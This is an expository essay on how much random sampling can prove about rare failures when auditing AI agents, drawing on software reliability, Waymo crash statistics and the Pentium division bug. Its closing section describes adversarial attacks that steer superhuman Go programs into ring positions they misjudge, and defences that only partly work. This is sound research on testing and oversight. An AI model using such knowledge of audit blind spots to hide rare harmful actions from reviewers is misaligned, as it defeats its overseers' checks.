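In practice, the tester did much better than this. Across 149 records, it had a high chance of finding a race even when there was only about one race warning for every 10 million events. One reason is that it reads many events. Under the paper's formulas, it reads about 1,700 stretches of 28,000 events each, or about 48 million events, for a program with 16 threads that hold at most three locks at once. Another reason is that an average record contains about 30 warnings even at that low rate, so the tester had several chances to find one.

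These results are encouraging for developers who want to find bugs with little computation, but they do not extend the guarantee. In one record, the tester found nothing in 50 runs because the conflicting events were always too far apart to fall within a single stretch. Al Thokair and colleagues advise developers to keep lowering ε as resources allow, and note that a pass does not prove that a record is free of races.

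### From "passed" to "safe"

If a system passes the test, we can conclude, with whatever confidence the tester provides, that it is close to correct. It may still be unsafe, because distance counts every wrong entry equally, even though some do more harm than others.

To get from distance to harm, the auditor also needs to know how bad a single failure can be. Suppose that at most a fraction ε of N entries are failures and that no failure does more than H of harm. Then

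total harm ≤ ε × N × H

If the agent's log is within 0.1% of having no failures, it contains at most 10,000 of them. If each failure can cost no more than $50, the total loss is at most $500,000, which a large company might tolerate. If a single action can lose up to $1 billion, the limit rises to $10 trillion. One failure is then enough for a disaster, even though a log with one failure is only 0.00001% away from having none. The test doesn't measure H, the largest loss a single action can cause, so H has to be estimated separately.

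Goldreich recommends settling for "close" in applications where an object that is close to having the property is almost as useful as one that has it. This is often true of images, a standard subject of property testing, because a few wrong pixels rarely matter. It is much less often true of computer programs, because one wrong instruction can make a program useless or dangerous.

He also describes cases where testing is worthwhile even if "close" is not good enough. Sometimes every object is either perfect or very bad. If a mistake in a tax formula would affect every invoice, for instance, a small sample will reveal it. But an auditor who relies on this needs evidence from outside the sample that small faults do not occur, and such evidence is hard to get for a system that can make one-off mistakes.

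A tester can also serve as a quick screen before a full inspection. It rejects badly wrong objects, and the inspector reads the rest in full. This saves effort if badly wrong objects are common, but any claim that the remaining objects are safe depends on the full inspection.

Another of Goldreich's cases is an object that someone can repair with an amount of work related to its distance from the property. In the flipped linear function, changing the one wrong value back takes almost no work, but finding it may take a million lookups.

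The same problem arises when researchers apply property testing to AI. In *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) define an aligned model as one that has desired properties. For example, a model that predicts how long cancer patients will survive should predict shorter survival for later stages. They widen the model's predictions into ranges and prove that these ranges contain a function that approximately has the property, measuring "approximately" by how often violations occur in the data. A model that gets the order wrong only for one rare type of patient could therefore score very well, even though it might badly mislead those patients' doctors.

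### Sampling in proportion to stakes

The natural response is to stop counting entries equally, which property testing allows. In Goldreich's more general definition, the distance between two lists is the probability that they differ at an entry drawn from any chosen distribution. The uniform distribution is the most common choice, but an auditor could instead draw each entry with probability proportional to the harm a failure there would cause.

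Financial auditors already do something like this. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor draws individual dollars at random from the total and examines the whole invoice or payment each dollar belongs to. A $10,000 payment is therefore 100 times as likely to come up on any draw as a $100 payment.

Suppose the agent's 10 million actions are all payments, totaling $1 billion, and the largest is $50 million. An auditor who samples 3,000 payments uniformly has a 0.03% chance of reading the largest one. If the auditor instead samples 3,000 dollars uniformly and reads the payment each one belongs to, each draw has a 5% chance of hitting the largest payment, so the auditor is practically certain to read it. Auditors often start at a random dollar and then take dollars at a fixed interval. Here the interval would be about $333,000, so the sample would include every payment of at least that size.

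A clean sample is then much more useful, because the rule of three limits the share of money in bad payments instead of the share of payments that are bad. After 3,000 clean draws, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that bad payments add up to no more than 0.1% of the money, or $1 million. The sample could still have missed thousands of small bad payments, but it had at least a 95% chance of catching any single bad payment of more than $1 million.

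The benefit depends on how unequal the stakes are. If any of the 10 million actions could be equally catastrophic, they all get the same weight and the sampling is uniform. If only some could be, the auditor can concentrate on those. Suppose a catastrophe has to be irreversible, and the auditor can identify in the log the 80,000 irreversible actions that Anthropic's figures imply. A random draw of 3,000 of them then has a 3.75% chance of including the one catastrophic action, which is still small but 125 times the chance under uniform sampling. To be certain of including it, the auditor would have to read all 80,000, which is a lot of work but far less than reading 10 million.

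### When nobody knows the stakes in advance

Monetary-unit sampling works well for payments because each amount is recorded before inspection, and a company cannot lose more on a payment than it paid out. But the method is unreliable for items whose recorded amount is too low. If a company owes a supplier $1 million but has recorded the debt as $100, the debt is no more likely to be selected than any other $100 item, so the sample will almost certainly miss it.

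The stakes of an AI agent's actions can be just as hard to judge from a log. An email that moves no money might still contain every customer's password. A one-line change to a settings file might do nothing or switch off a safety system. Auditors often have to inspect an action to learn how much harm it could do, so they choose the sample before they know.

If the auditor's estimates are wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion. Suppose the estimated stakes add up to W, and the true stakes of an action are never more than r times the estimate. After n clean draws, the limit on the total harm from bad actions becomes

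r × 3W/n

In the payments example, with r equal to 100, the limit rises from $1 million to $100 million. If the auditor gives a dangerous action a weight of zero, the sample can never include it, so there is no limit.

Weighted sampling can then be worse than uniform sampling. Suppose the auditor estimates the stakes of a catastrophic action at $10, out of a total of $1 billion. The chance that 3,000 weighted draws include it is 0.003%, a tenth of its chance in a uniform sample.

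A *distribution-free* tester doesn't need to know the weights. It works for any distribution, as long as it can get entries drawn from that distribution. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) lists such testers for many types of function. They are useful when the distribution that matters is the one the system encounters in use, because a log of real actions supplies the samples. But no similar source supplies actions in proportion to the harm they could do.

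A related difficulty arises with objects that are mostly empty. A network of 10,000 computers has about 50 million possible links. If it has only 5,000 links, it differs from a network with no links in 0.01% of those places. *Polynomial Property Testing* (2025) notes that the usual distance cannot distinguish such sparse networks from empty ones. *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) studies one solution for functions that rarely output 1. This solution measures distance relative to the number of inputs where the output is 1, and gives the tester random examples of those inputs. If an output of 1 meant "this action is a failure", the auditor would have to be given random failures, which are what the audit is supposed to find.

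An auditor who doubts the estimates can split the sample, drawing 1,500 actions by estimated stakes and 1,500 uniformly. Every action is then at least half as likely to be drawn as it would be in a fully uniform sample, however badly the auditor has misjudged its stakes. A single catastrophic action that looks harmless in the log still has only about a 0.015% chance of being drawn.

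## How large a sample a guarantee against rare harm needs

The auditor in the running example began with 3,000 actions and asked what they proved. A company that wants protection from a particular disaster has to start instead with a *tail guarantee*, which is a claim, at a stated confidence level, that the probability of a very harmful event is at most some stated tiny value. It then works out how many clean cases would support that claim.

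### From tolerable harm to sample size

If S is the worst possible severity, the rule of three limits the expected harm per case after n clean cases, with 95% confidence, to

3S/n

Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of $1 million a year from its AI agent. At 10 million actions a year, that is 10 cents per action. If no action can lose more than $50, setting 3 × $50/n equal to $0.10 gives n = 1,500, so an audit of 3,000 actions is more than enough. If one action can lose $1 billion, n is 30 billion, or 3,000 years of the agent's actions.

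If the harm from each failure, S, has no known upper limit, no sample can limit the expected harm. For any sample size n, an agent that fails at a rate of 1/(20n) has at most an n × 1/(20n), or 5%, chance of a failure appearing in the sample, so it passes at least 95% of the time. Its expected harm per action is S/(20n), which has no upper limit if S has none. If the auditor reads ten times as many actions, a failure ten times as severe cancels the gain. A spending limit that the agent cannot override would cap S.

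### Clean cases needed for each failure rate

To guarantee only that the failure rate is below p, the sample size n must be large enough that (1 − p)^n is at most 5% for 95% confidence, or at most 1% for 99% confidence. The reviewer times in this table assume one minute per case and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases (95%) | Reviewer time (95%) | Clean cases (99%) | Reviewer time (99%) |
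|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours | 459 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours | 4,603 | 77 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 months | 46,050 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 years | 460,000 | 3.8 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 years | 4.6 million | 38 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 years | 46 million | 380 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 2,500 years | 460 million | 3,800 years |
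| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 25,000 years | 4.6 billion | 38,000 years |

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases, whereas raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many, and raising it from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers random testing feasible for software failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling, which draws more cases from where failures are more common, can sometimes reach lower rates.

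The table also assumes that the sample contains no failures. An agent that fails at exactly the rate in the first column has only a 5% chance of passing the 95% test, so a company whose agent only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail to prove it. An agent that fails at a tenth of that rate passes about 74% of the time, and one that fails at a hundredth passes about 97% of the time.

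Nuclear engineers have carried out a test of the size in the second row. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The software was allowed to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies, and the utility company offered to run it through 5,000 simulated ones, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. The requirement was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler backup system that did not rely on software. The company had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies, and everyone accepted that the testers could tell whether the software had responded correctly.

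If the software failed during the test, the company would have to fix the fault and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence of poor software. By their calculation, if the software failed on the 1,000th emergency, the repaired version should have to handle another 5,635 without failing. They give no credit for the repair, since the fault may have contributed very little to the failure rate, and they warn that a bad repair could make the software worse.

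### The effect of scale

The sample also has to grow with the number of times people will use the system. Let V be the number of future uses. The expected number of failures is pV, and the chance of at least one failure is never more than that. To keep both at or below 0.05, p must be at most 0.05/V. Setting the rule of three's limit equal to this value gives

3/n = 0.05/V, so n = 60V

The audit needs 60 times as many clean cases as the deployment has uses. To cover the agent's next 10 million actions, it needs 600 million clean cases, which would take one reviewer 5,000 years to read. The same reviewer could read the 10 million actions themselves in about 83 years, so checking every action before the agent carries it out would take one sixtieth of the work of showing in advance that such checks are unnecessary.

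An audit as large as the deployment, even if it found no failures, would limit the expected number of failures only to three. The guarantee from a given audit also weakens as the product is used more. If a company tests an agent on 60,000 cases without a failure before a trial of 1,000 uses, it meets the 0.05 standard. If the agent then handles a million uses, the same 60,000 clean cases allow up to 50 expected failures, even if the agent has not changed.

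The factor of 60 comes from a strict standard, which is 95% confidence that the chance of any failure is below 5%. An auditor could instead ask for a 95% chance that the next V uses are all sound. Under a uniform prior, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + V + 1), which reaches 95% when n is about 19V. This takes about a third as many checks, but still far more than the number of uses in the deployment.

Littlewood and Wright make the same comparison for the reactor. Starting from a uniform prior, 4,602 emergencies without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But the chance of no failures is 99% over only the next 46 emergencies, and it falls to 82% over the next 1,000. They call it "dangerously misleading" to treat the first result as if the failure rate were known to be 1 in 1,000. The remaining 1% of doubt covers every rate from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure,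 and the 99% figure doesn't show how high the rate would be in that case.

### A million years of testing

Aircraft makers face much stricter requirements. Under US aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of the same type. Rushby shows how this leads to a figure of one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If an aircraft has 100 different ways to fail catastrophically, each must have a rate of no more than about one in a billion per hour to keep the fleet's expected number of catastrophes from exceeding one. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate for one of the 100 would take 3 billion hours without that failure, or 300 times the life of the whole fleet.

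Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would last for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before it failed. With 10 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114,155 years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. They add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

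Even 114 years is too short, because a test that stops at the first failure is poor evidence. If the testers allow a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, a system ten times worse will still pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the worse system's chance of passing to about 1%, but the test then takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. A test with no failures would take just as long, since the rule of three requires 30 billion failure-free hours.

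Butler and Finelli then considered whether debugging could shorten the process. Programmers usually fix each bug as it appears, so they might fit a curve to the falling failure rate and predict when the software will be good enough. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, their estimates for finding the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

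Debugging slows down like this because the most common faults appear first, leaving the rare ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

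Separate teams can write several versions of the software and let the versions vote. To show that joint failures are rare enough in such a system, testers would still have to run it for about as long as a single version with the same requirement. If three versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, independently, two of them would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

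Running the tests faster than real time helps with some systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. Testers also have to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

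### Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion, and their reply to readers

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to a billion more.

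A more confident prior could make up the difference, but only if it already contains most of the conclusion. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours, essentially has to believe the system has those odds before the test begins. A good track record does not justify such a belief either. If a development method has produced eight good systems in eight attempts, the rule of succession gives the ninth only a 90% chance of being good.

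In practice, certifiers rely heavily on how developers wrote and checked the software. Rushby describes the aviation guideline of the time, DO-178B, which set 65 objectives for software whose failure would be "hazardous" and 66 for software whose failure would be "catastrophic". The failure rates associated with the two categories differ by a factor of about 100. Rushby asks how one more objective, a stricter kind of code testing, could account for such a large difference.

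Other writers have often cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never set one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, and it changes as technology improves. They call it absurd to apply the same limit to nuclear protection software, some of which needs only a few lines of code, and to the huge networks of programs that run air traffic control.

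They also acknowledge that computers had become much cheaper and faster since their original paper, so developers could simulate far longer tests. But they worry that other doubts then matter more. The software that runs the tests might contain a mistake, or the *oracle*, which decides whether each result is correct, might accept a wrong result.

Even a small doubt about whether tests can reveal a fault can limit the assurance that any number of them provides. Suppose an auditor thinks a system is equally likely to have a dangerous fault or to have none, and sees a 1% chance that the tests cannot reveal the fault. After an unlimited number of clean tests, only two possibilities remain: the system has no fault, which had a starting probability of 50%, or it has a fault that the tests cannot reveal, which had a starting probability of 0.5%. The probability of a fault is then 0.5/50.5, or about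 1%, and more tests of the same kind cannot reduce it.

Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers now defend certifying systems without proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate on the grounds that such proof is impossible. Others reject probabilities for software altogether. Littlewood and Strigini still prefer to state the uncertainty in numbers, even when confidence in a system turns out to be low. People can then decide openly whether to accept the risk, set a less demanding requirement or keep the system out of use.

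### Why 59 runs can be enough for a different guarantee

Some guarantees about extreme results need far fewer cases. Suppose an engineer runs a simulation n times with randomly varied inputs and records the worst result. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, the level that only 5% of results exceed. The chance that all n runs fall below it is

0.95^n

The chance that every run falls below the 95th percentile is 5.1% with 58 runs and 4.8% with 59. So after 59 runs, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the worst result seen is above the 95th percentile.

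Nuclear safety analysts use this rule, from the statistician Samuel Wilks, when they simulate accidents such as a loss of cooling water. They run the simulation 59 times and check that the highest fuel temperature stays within the legal limit. If it does, they have 95% confidence that at least 95% of such accidents would stay within it.

The rule requires few runs because it concerns a fairly common event. The same calculation gives the number of clean checks needed to rule out a failure rate of 5%, and the rule of three gives almost the same answer, 60. A guarantee about the 99.9th percentile takes 2,995 runs, as in the table, and one about the level that only one result in a billion exceeds takes 3 billion.

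The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the results beyond the percentile could be. Suppose one AI agent never loses more than $50 on an action, while another behaves identically except that it loses $1 billion on one action in 1,000. The 95th percentile of losses is the same for both. The second agent has a 94% chance of getting through 59 actions without a large loss, although its expected loss is about $1 million per action.

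This kind of guarantee suits a reactor better than an AI agent, because the simulated accident is itself very unlikely. The remaining 5% is a share of those rare accidents, and the reactor has further defences if the fuel overheats. If the 59 runs were instead a sample of an AI agent's everyday work, the remaining 5% would be 500,000 actions a year.

### Driverless cars: a very large sample

Few systems have had as much real-world testing as driverless cars. By 2016, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that year that demonstrating the cars were safe would take between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet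 would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse. This figure again follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

Waymo's taxis have since driven almost that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

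These results are strong evidence about injuries. The 95% reduction corresponds to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. So few crashes could partly reflect luck, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is still only about 7.8.

An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also found a large reduction in crashes, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report will become unsustainable as fleets grow, so the effort of judging cases is a problem here too.

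The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). That gives an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average in the RAND calculation. Human drivers with that average would also have about a 58% chance of causing no deaths over the same distance.

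If Waymo's full 271.3 million miles had included no deaths, the upper limit would be about 1.1 per 100 million, almost exactly the human average. But Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. A fatal crash can also involve a Waymo that did not cause it. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after another car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, CBS News reported. Waymo's injury figures count crashes regardless of fault. If it counted deaths the same way, a single death would raise the distance needed for the upper limit to match the human average from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Showing a death rate 80% below the human average, similar to the reduction in injuries, would take almost 1.4 billion miles even with no deaths.

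Cars are also a favourable case for this method. One crash rarely kills more than a few people, so S is small and well understood, and self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers. Neither is true of an AI agent that could cause an unprecedented disaster.

Waymo's mileage also combines many versions of its software, and averaging over them can hide a specific fault. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether a software update had kept Waymo's cars from driving past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the update. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents would not have appeared in its injury statistics, however many miles the cars had driven.

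## Failures concentrated in a few inputs

A driverless car that mishandled only stopped school buses could still have an excellent record per mile, because it would rarely encounter one. Any system can have a low average failure rate and still fail consistently in one rare situation.

Suppose two AI agents each fail on one request in 100,000. The first has the same chance of failing on every request. The second fails whenever a customer asks for a refund in Icelandic krónur, which happens once in 100,000 requests, and handles everything else correctly. For each agent, an auditor who reads 3,000 random requests has a 97% chance of finding nothing wrong.

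The two audits look the same because a random draw averages over inputs. Let A(x) be the probability that the auditor draws input x, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. The chance that one draw is a failure is

p = Σ A(x) f(x)

As with the invoices dated 29 February, the chance of a clean sample depends only on this sum, not on how the failures are spread over the inputs. If the auditor samples enough requests to find some failures, the number found also has the same distribution for both agents. The auditor would have to examine those failures to notice that they all involve krónur.

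Customers would notice a large difference between the two agents. Someone who sends the first agent 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, and trying again almost always fixes the mistake. If someone asks the second agent for 100 refunds in krónur, all 100 requests fail, so trying again never helps.

### The Pentium division flaw

Failures can be this concentrated without anyone hiding them. In 1993 Intel began selling the Pentium, a processor with a new, faster method of division. As in long division on paper, the chip works out the answer one digit at a time. It looks up each digit in a table, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the amount still left to divide. *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* (Halfhill, 1995) describes a table of 2,048 cells, of which 1,066 should have held values. Five of those cells held a 0 instead of a 2. The method sometimes allows a choice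 between two neighbouring digits, but it cannot recover from a 0 in place of a 2.

Intel blamed a script that dropped five entries while copying the table onto the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) disputes this explanation, based on a reconstruction of the table from the chip's transistors, viewed under a microscope. It finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end.

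The chip got about one in 9 billion random divisions wrong. If each of the 34 steps in a division were equally likely to use any of the 1,066 entries, about 15% of divisions would go wrong. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, explains that the chip can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor has six consecutive ones at a particular place in its binary form. The divisor's leading bits must also match one of the five patterns that select a column with a bad entry, so only 5 in every 1,024 random divisors are risky. Even with a risky divisor, very few dividends lead to a bad entry.

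The failure rate therefore depends enormously on which numbers the chip is dividing.

| Numbers divided | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Two random numbers | 1 in 9 billion |
| A random number by a random risky divisor | about 1 in 44 million |
| A number by one just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| Two whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by a millionth | about 1 in 400 |
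| 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 | certain |

The second row follows from the first row and the share of risky divisors. The third is an estimate by Tim Coe, an engineer who worked out the chip's method from its mistakes, reported in Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*. The fourth comes from Pratt's *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995) and counts only relative errors of at least one in a million. The pair in the last row gives the same wrong answer every time on every flawed chip.

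### Why the tests missed it

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. A million random divisions have about a 0.01% chance, and a billion have about 11%. *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* (Coe, 1994) quotes the investigator Andreas Kaiser, who found only a few wrong results in about 25 billion random arguments. Large collections of ordinary calculations also missed the flaw. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), by the makers of the mathematics program Mathematica, reports that their routine tests never ran into it naturally.

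In *My Perspective on Pentium*, Intel's president, Grove (1994), wrote that the company had tested the Pentium more extensively than any earlier chip. Intel found the error during further testing in the summer of 1994, about a year after the launch, and was puzzled that nobody had encountered it earlier.

Yet one finished chip could have done all 27 billion divisions in under four hours. A 90-megahertz Pentium could do up to two million divisions a second, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*. The testers would also have needed a reliable way to check each answer, such as a second processor of a different design.

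Hand-written tests can also miss a flaw because they are based on the same mistake as the design. Engineers commonly aim to exercise every part of a design at least once, but Pratt points out that someone who believes a table cell is unreachable will not write a test to reach it. Random tests don't depend on that belief, and Pratt thinks they had a better chance of finding the flaw.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician who was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers, was the first person outside Intel to find the flaw. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how he noticed in October 1994 that a Pentium and an older 486 gave different totals. He traced the difference to one pair of primes, then spent more than two weeks ruling out his own code, the compiler and the rest of the computer. If he had used only one machine, he would have had no reason to doubt the total. Intel eventually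 offered to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million.

### How Intel and IBM reached such different estimates

Before the Pentium recall, Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which stopped selling Pentium computers in December 1994, estimated once every 24 days.

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely in both numbers, which gives the rate of one in 9 billion, and that a user performs 1,000 divisions a day. One error would then take 9 million days. (That is closer to 25,000 years than to 27,000, but 27,000 is the figure Intel published.)

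IBM Research (1994) objected that people don't divide random bits. Computers store most decimal fractions slightly inaccurately, so 4.1 minus 1.1 comes out just below 3, which is a risky divisor. IBM's researchers randomly added and subtracted ten prices below $10, and repeated this 100,000 times. In 188 of those trials, the result was a particularly dangerous kind of risky divisor. Fewer than one in 13 billion random bit patterns are of that kind.

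Based on several such experiments, IBM assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was dangerous and that one dividend in 100,000 would produce an error with such a divisor. Multiplying the two gives one error in 100 million divisions. IBM also assumed that a spreadsheet does about 4,700 divisions a second while recalculating and that a user spends 15 minutes a day recalculating, which comes to 4.2 million divisions a day.

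Combining each company's error rate with each company's usage gives the following average times between errors.

| | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error in 9 billion (Intel) | 25,000 years | 6 years |
| 1 error in 100 million (IBM) | 270 years | 24 days |

IBM's estimate of the error rate was 90 times Intel's, but its estimate of usage was 4,200 times Intel's, so most of the disagreement was about how many divisions users perform.

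IBM's usage figure is the weaker of its two assumptions. Gwennap points out that a recalculation mostly repeats divisions the computer has already done. Since the flaw is deterministic, repeating a division that was right the first time adds no risk. A user would have to put millions of different numbers through a spreadsheet each day to justify IBM's estimate. IBM also had a commercial interest because it made a competing processor.

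The error rate is harder to establish. Halfhill reports that Intel checked 510 spreadsheets from its own departments and said they supported its estimate. Pratt simulated a different kind of work, starting from the number 1 and repeatedly adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the results. He found 12 errors in 50 million divisions, or one in about 4 million, far higher than even IBM's rate. *Study Finds Both IBM, Intel Off on Error Rate* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) describes tests by the magazine PC Week, which suggested that people who often divide large numbers could encounter an error every 44 days.

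Nicely sided with Intel. About a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without reporting the error, and in five years nobody at his workplace claimed a reward for finding it in ordinary use. This is good evidence that the flaw rarely caused noticeable trouble, but weaker evidence about how often wrong answers occurred, because more than 80% of the errors were beyond the sixth digit, where few spreadsheet users would look.

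William Kahan, an expert on computer arithmetic, criticised Intel's figure for relying on "assertions about the probability of events whose probability we don't know" (Markoff, 1994, *Circuit Flaw Causes Pentium Chip to Miscalculate, Intel Admits*). Intel had accurately measured the failure rate on random numbers, but its estimate for spreadsheet users also depended on the distribution of numbers in their spreadsheets, which Intel could not learn by testing random divisions.

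### How far a failure rate can rise when the inputs change

An auditor can limit the failure rate in deployment without knowing where the failures are, but only by limiting how much the inputs can change. Let D(x) be the probability of input x in deployment. Suppose that no input is more than M times as likely in deployment as in the audit, so that D(x) ≤ M × A(x) for every x. Then

deployment failure rate = Σ D(x) f(x) ≤ Σ M × A(x) f(x) = M × audit failure rate

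If all the failures are on inputs that are exactly M times as common in deployment, the failure rate is multiplied by M. By the rule of three, if there are no failures in a sample of n cases, the deployment failure rate is at most 3M/n, with 95% confidence.

Suppose the company whose agent fails on every refund in krónur opens a shop in Reykjavik, and these refunds rise from one request in 100,000 to one in 1,000. M is then 100. The agent has not changed, but its failure rate rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, or from 100 failures a year to 10,000. The earlier clean audit of 3,000 requests had put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. That bound is now 10%, and the auditor would need 300,000 clean requests from the old distribution to bring it back to 0.1%.

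That limit of 10% is very cautious, because it allows for the possibility that every failing input has become 100 times as common. If the auditor knows that only krónur refunds have become more common, the limit can be much tighter. The worst case is that the agent fails on all of them, which adds 0.1% to the total. The other requests are no more common than before, so they still contribute at most 0.1%. The combined limit is 0.2%. In general, if S is the set of inputs that have become more than M times as likely,

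deployment failure rate ≤ M × audit failure rate + D(S)

where D(S) is the share of deployment that falls in S.

Without such an M, or a limit on D(S), the audit failure rate does not bound the failure rate in deployment. If the audit contained no krónur refunds, the ratio D(x)/A(x) for them would be infinite. The agent could have an audit failure rate of zero and still fail on every krónur refund. If the company then used it only in Iceland, it could fail on every refund it handled.

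The factor M can be very large even when the new inputs look ordinary. The Pentium failed about 22 million times as often on whole numbers that Pratt had slightly reduced as on random numbers. By the bound, some pairs of these reduced numbers must have been at least that many times as likely in Pratt's test as in random testing. An auditor who described both tests as "dividing two numbers" would have missed this difference.

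Auditors of language models have a similar problem. They cannot measure M one prompt at a time, because almost every long prompt is new. They can compare broad categories, such as languages or types of task, and find that none has become more than twice as common. But to use M = 2 in the bound, they must assume that the mix of prompts within each category has stayed the same. That assumption fails if one unusual kind of request becomes much more common within its category, even if the category totals don't change.

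### Weak spots in superhuman Go programs

The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any human, yet researchers have found a type of position that these programs badly misjudge. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, one of the strongest programs, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (first posted in November 2022). They trained a second program to beat KataGo by having it play KataGo many times.

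Their first attack led KataGo to end games too early, and it lost under the strict scoring rules used for computer play. Some Go players objected that this exploited a technicality. In 2023, a second attack won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength without relying on that technicality. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring itself. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

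The attacking program does not play Go well in general. A large random sample of ordinary games would correctly show that KataGo almost always beats humans, since such rings seldom matter in those games. But an opponent who knows the weakness can steer every game towards it. Ring positions then become so much more common that the record from ordinary games gives no useful upper bound on how often KataGo will lose.

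The weakness was hard to remove even once it was known. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on positions of this kind, the second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and the third used a different neural network design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but new attackers still won 91% of their games against the first defence and more than three-quarters against each of the others, mostly with variations on the same ring. Training on the known examples had protected only part of the weak region.

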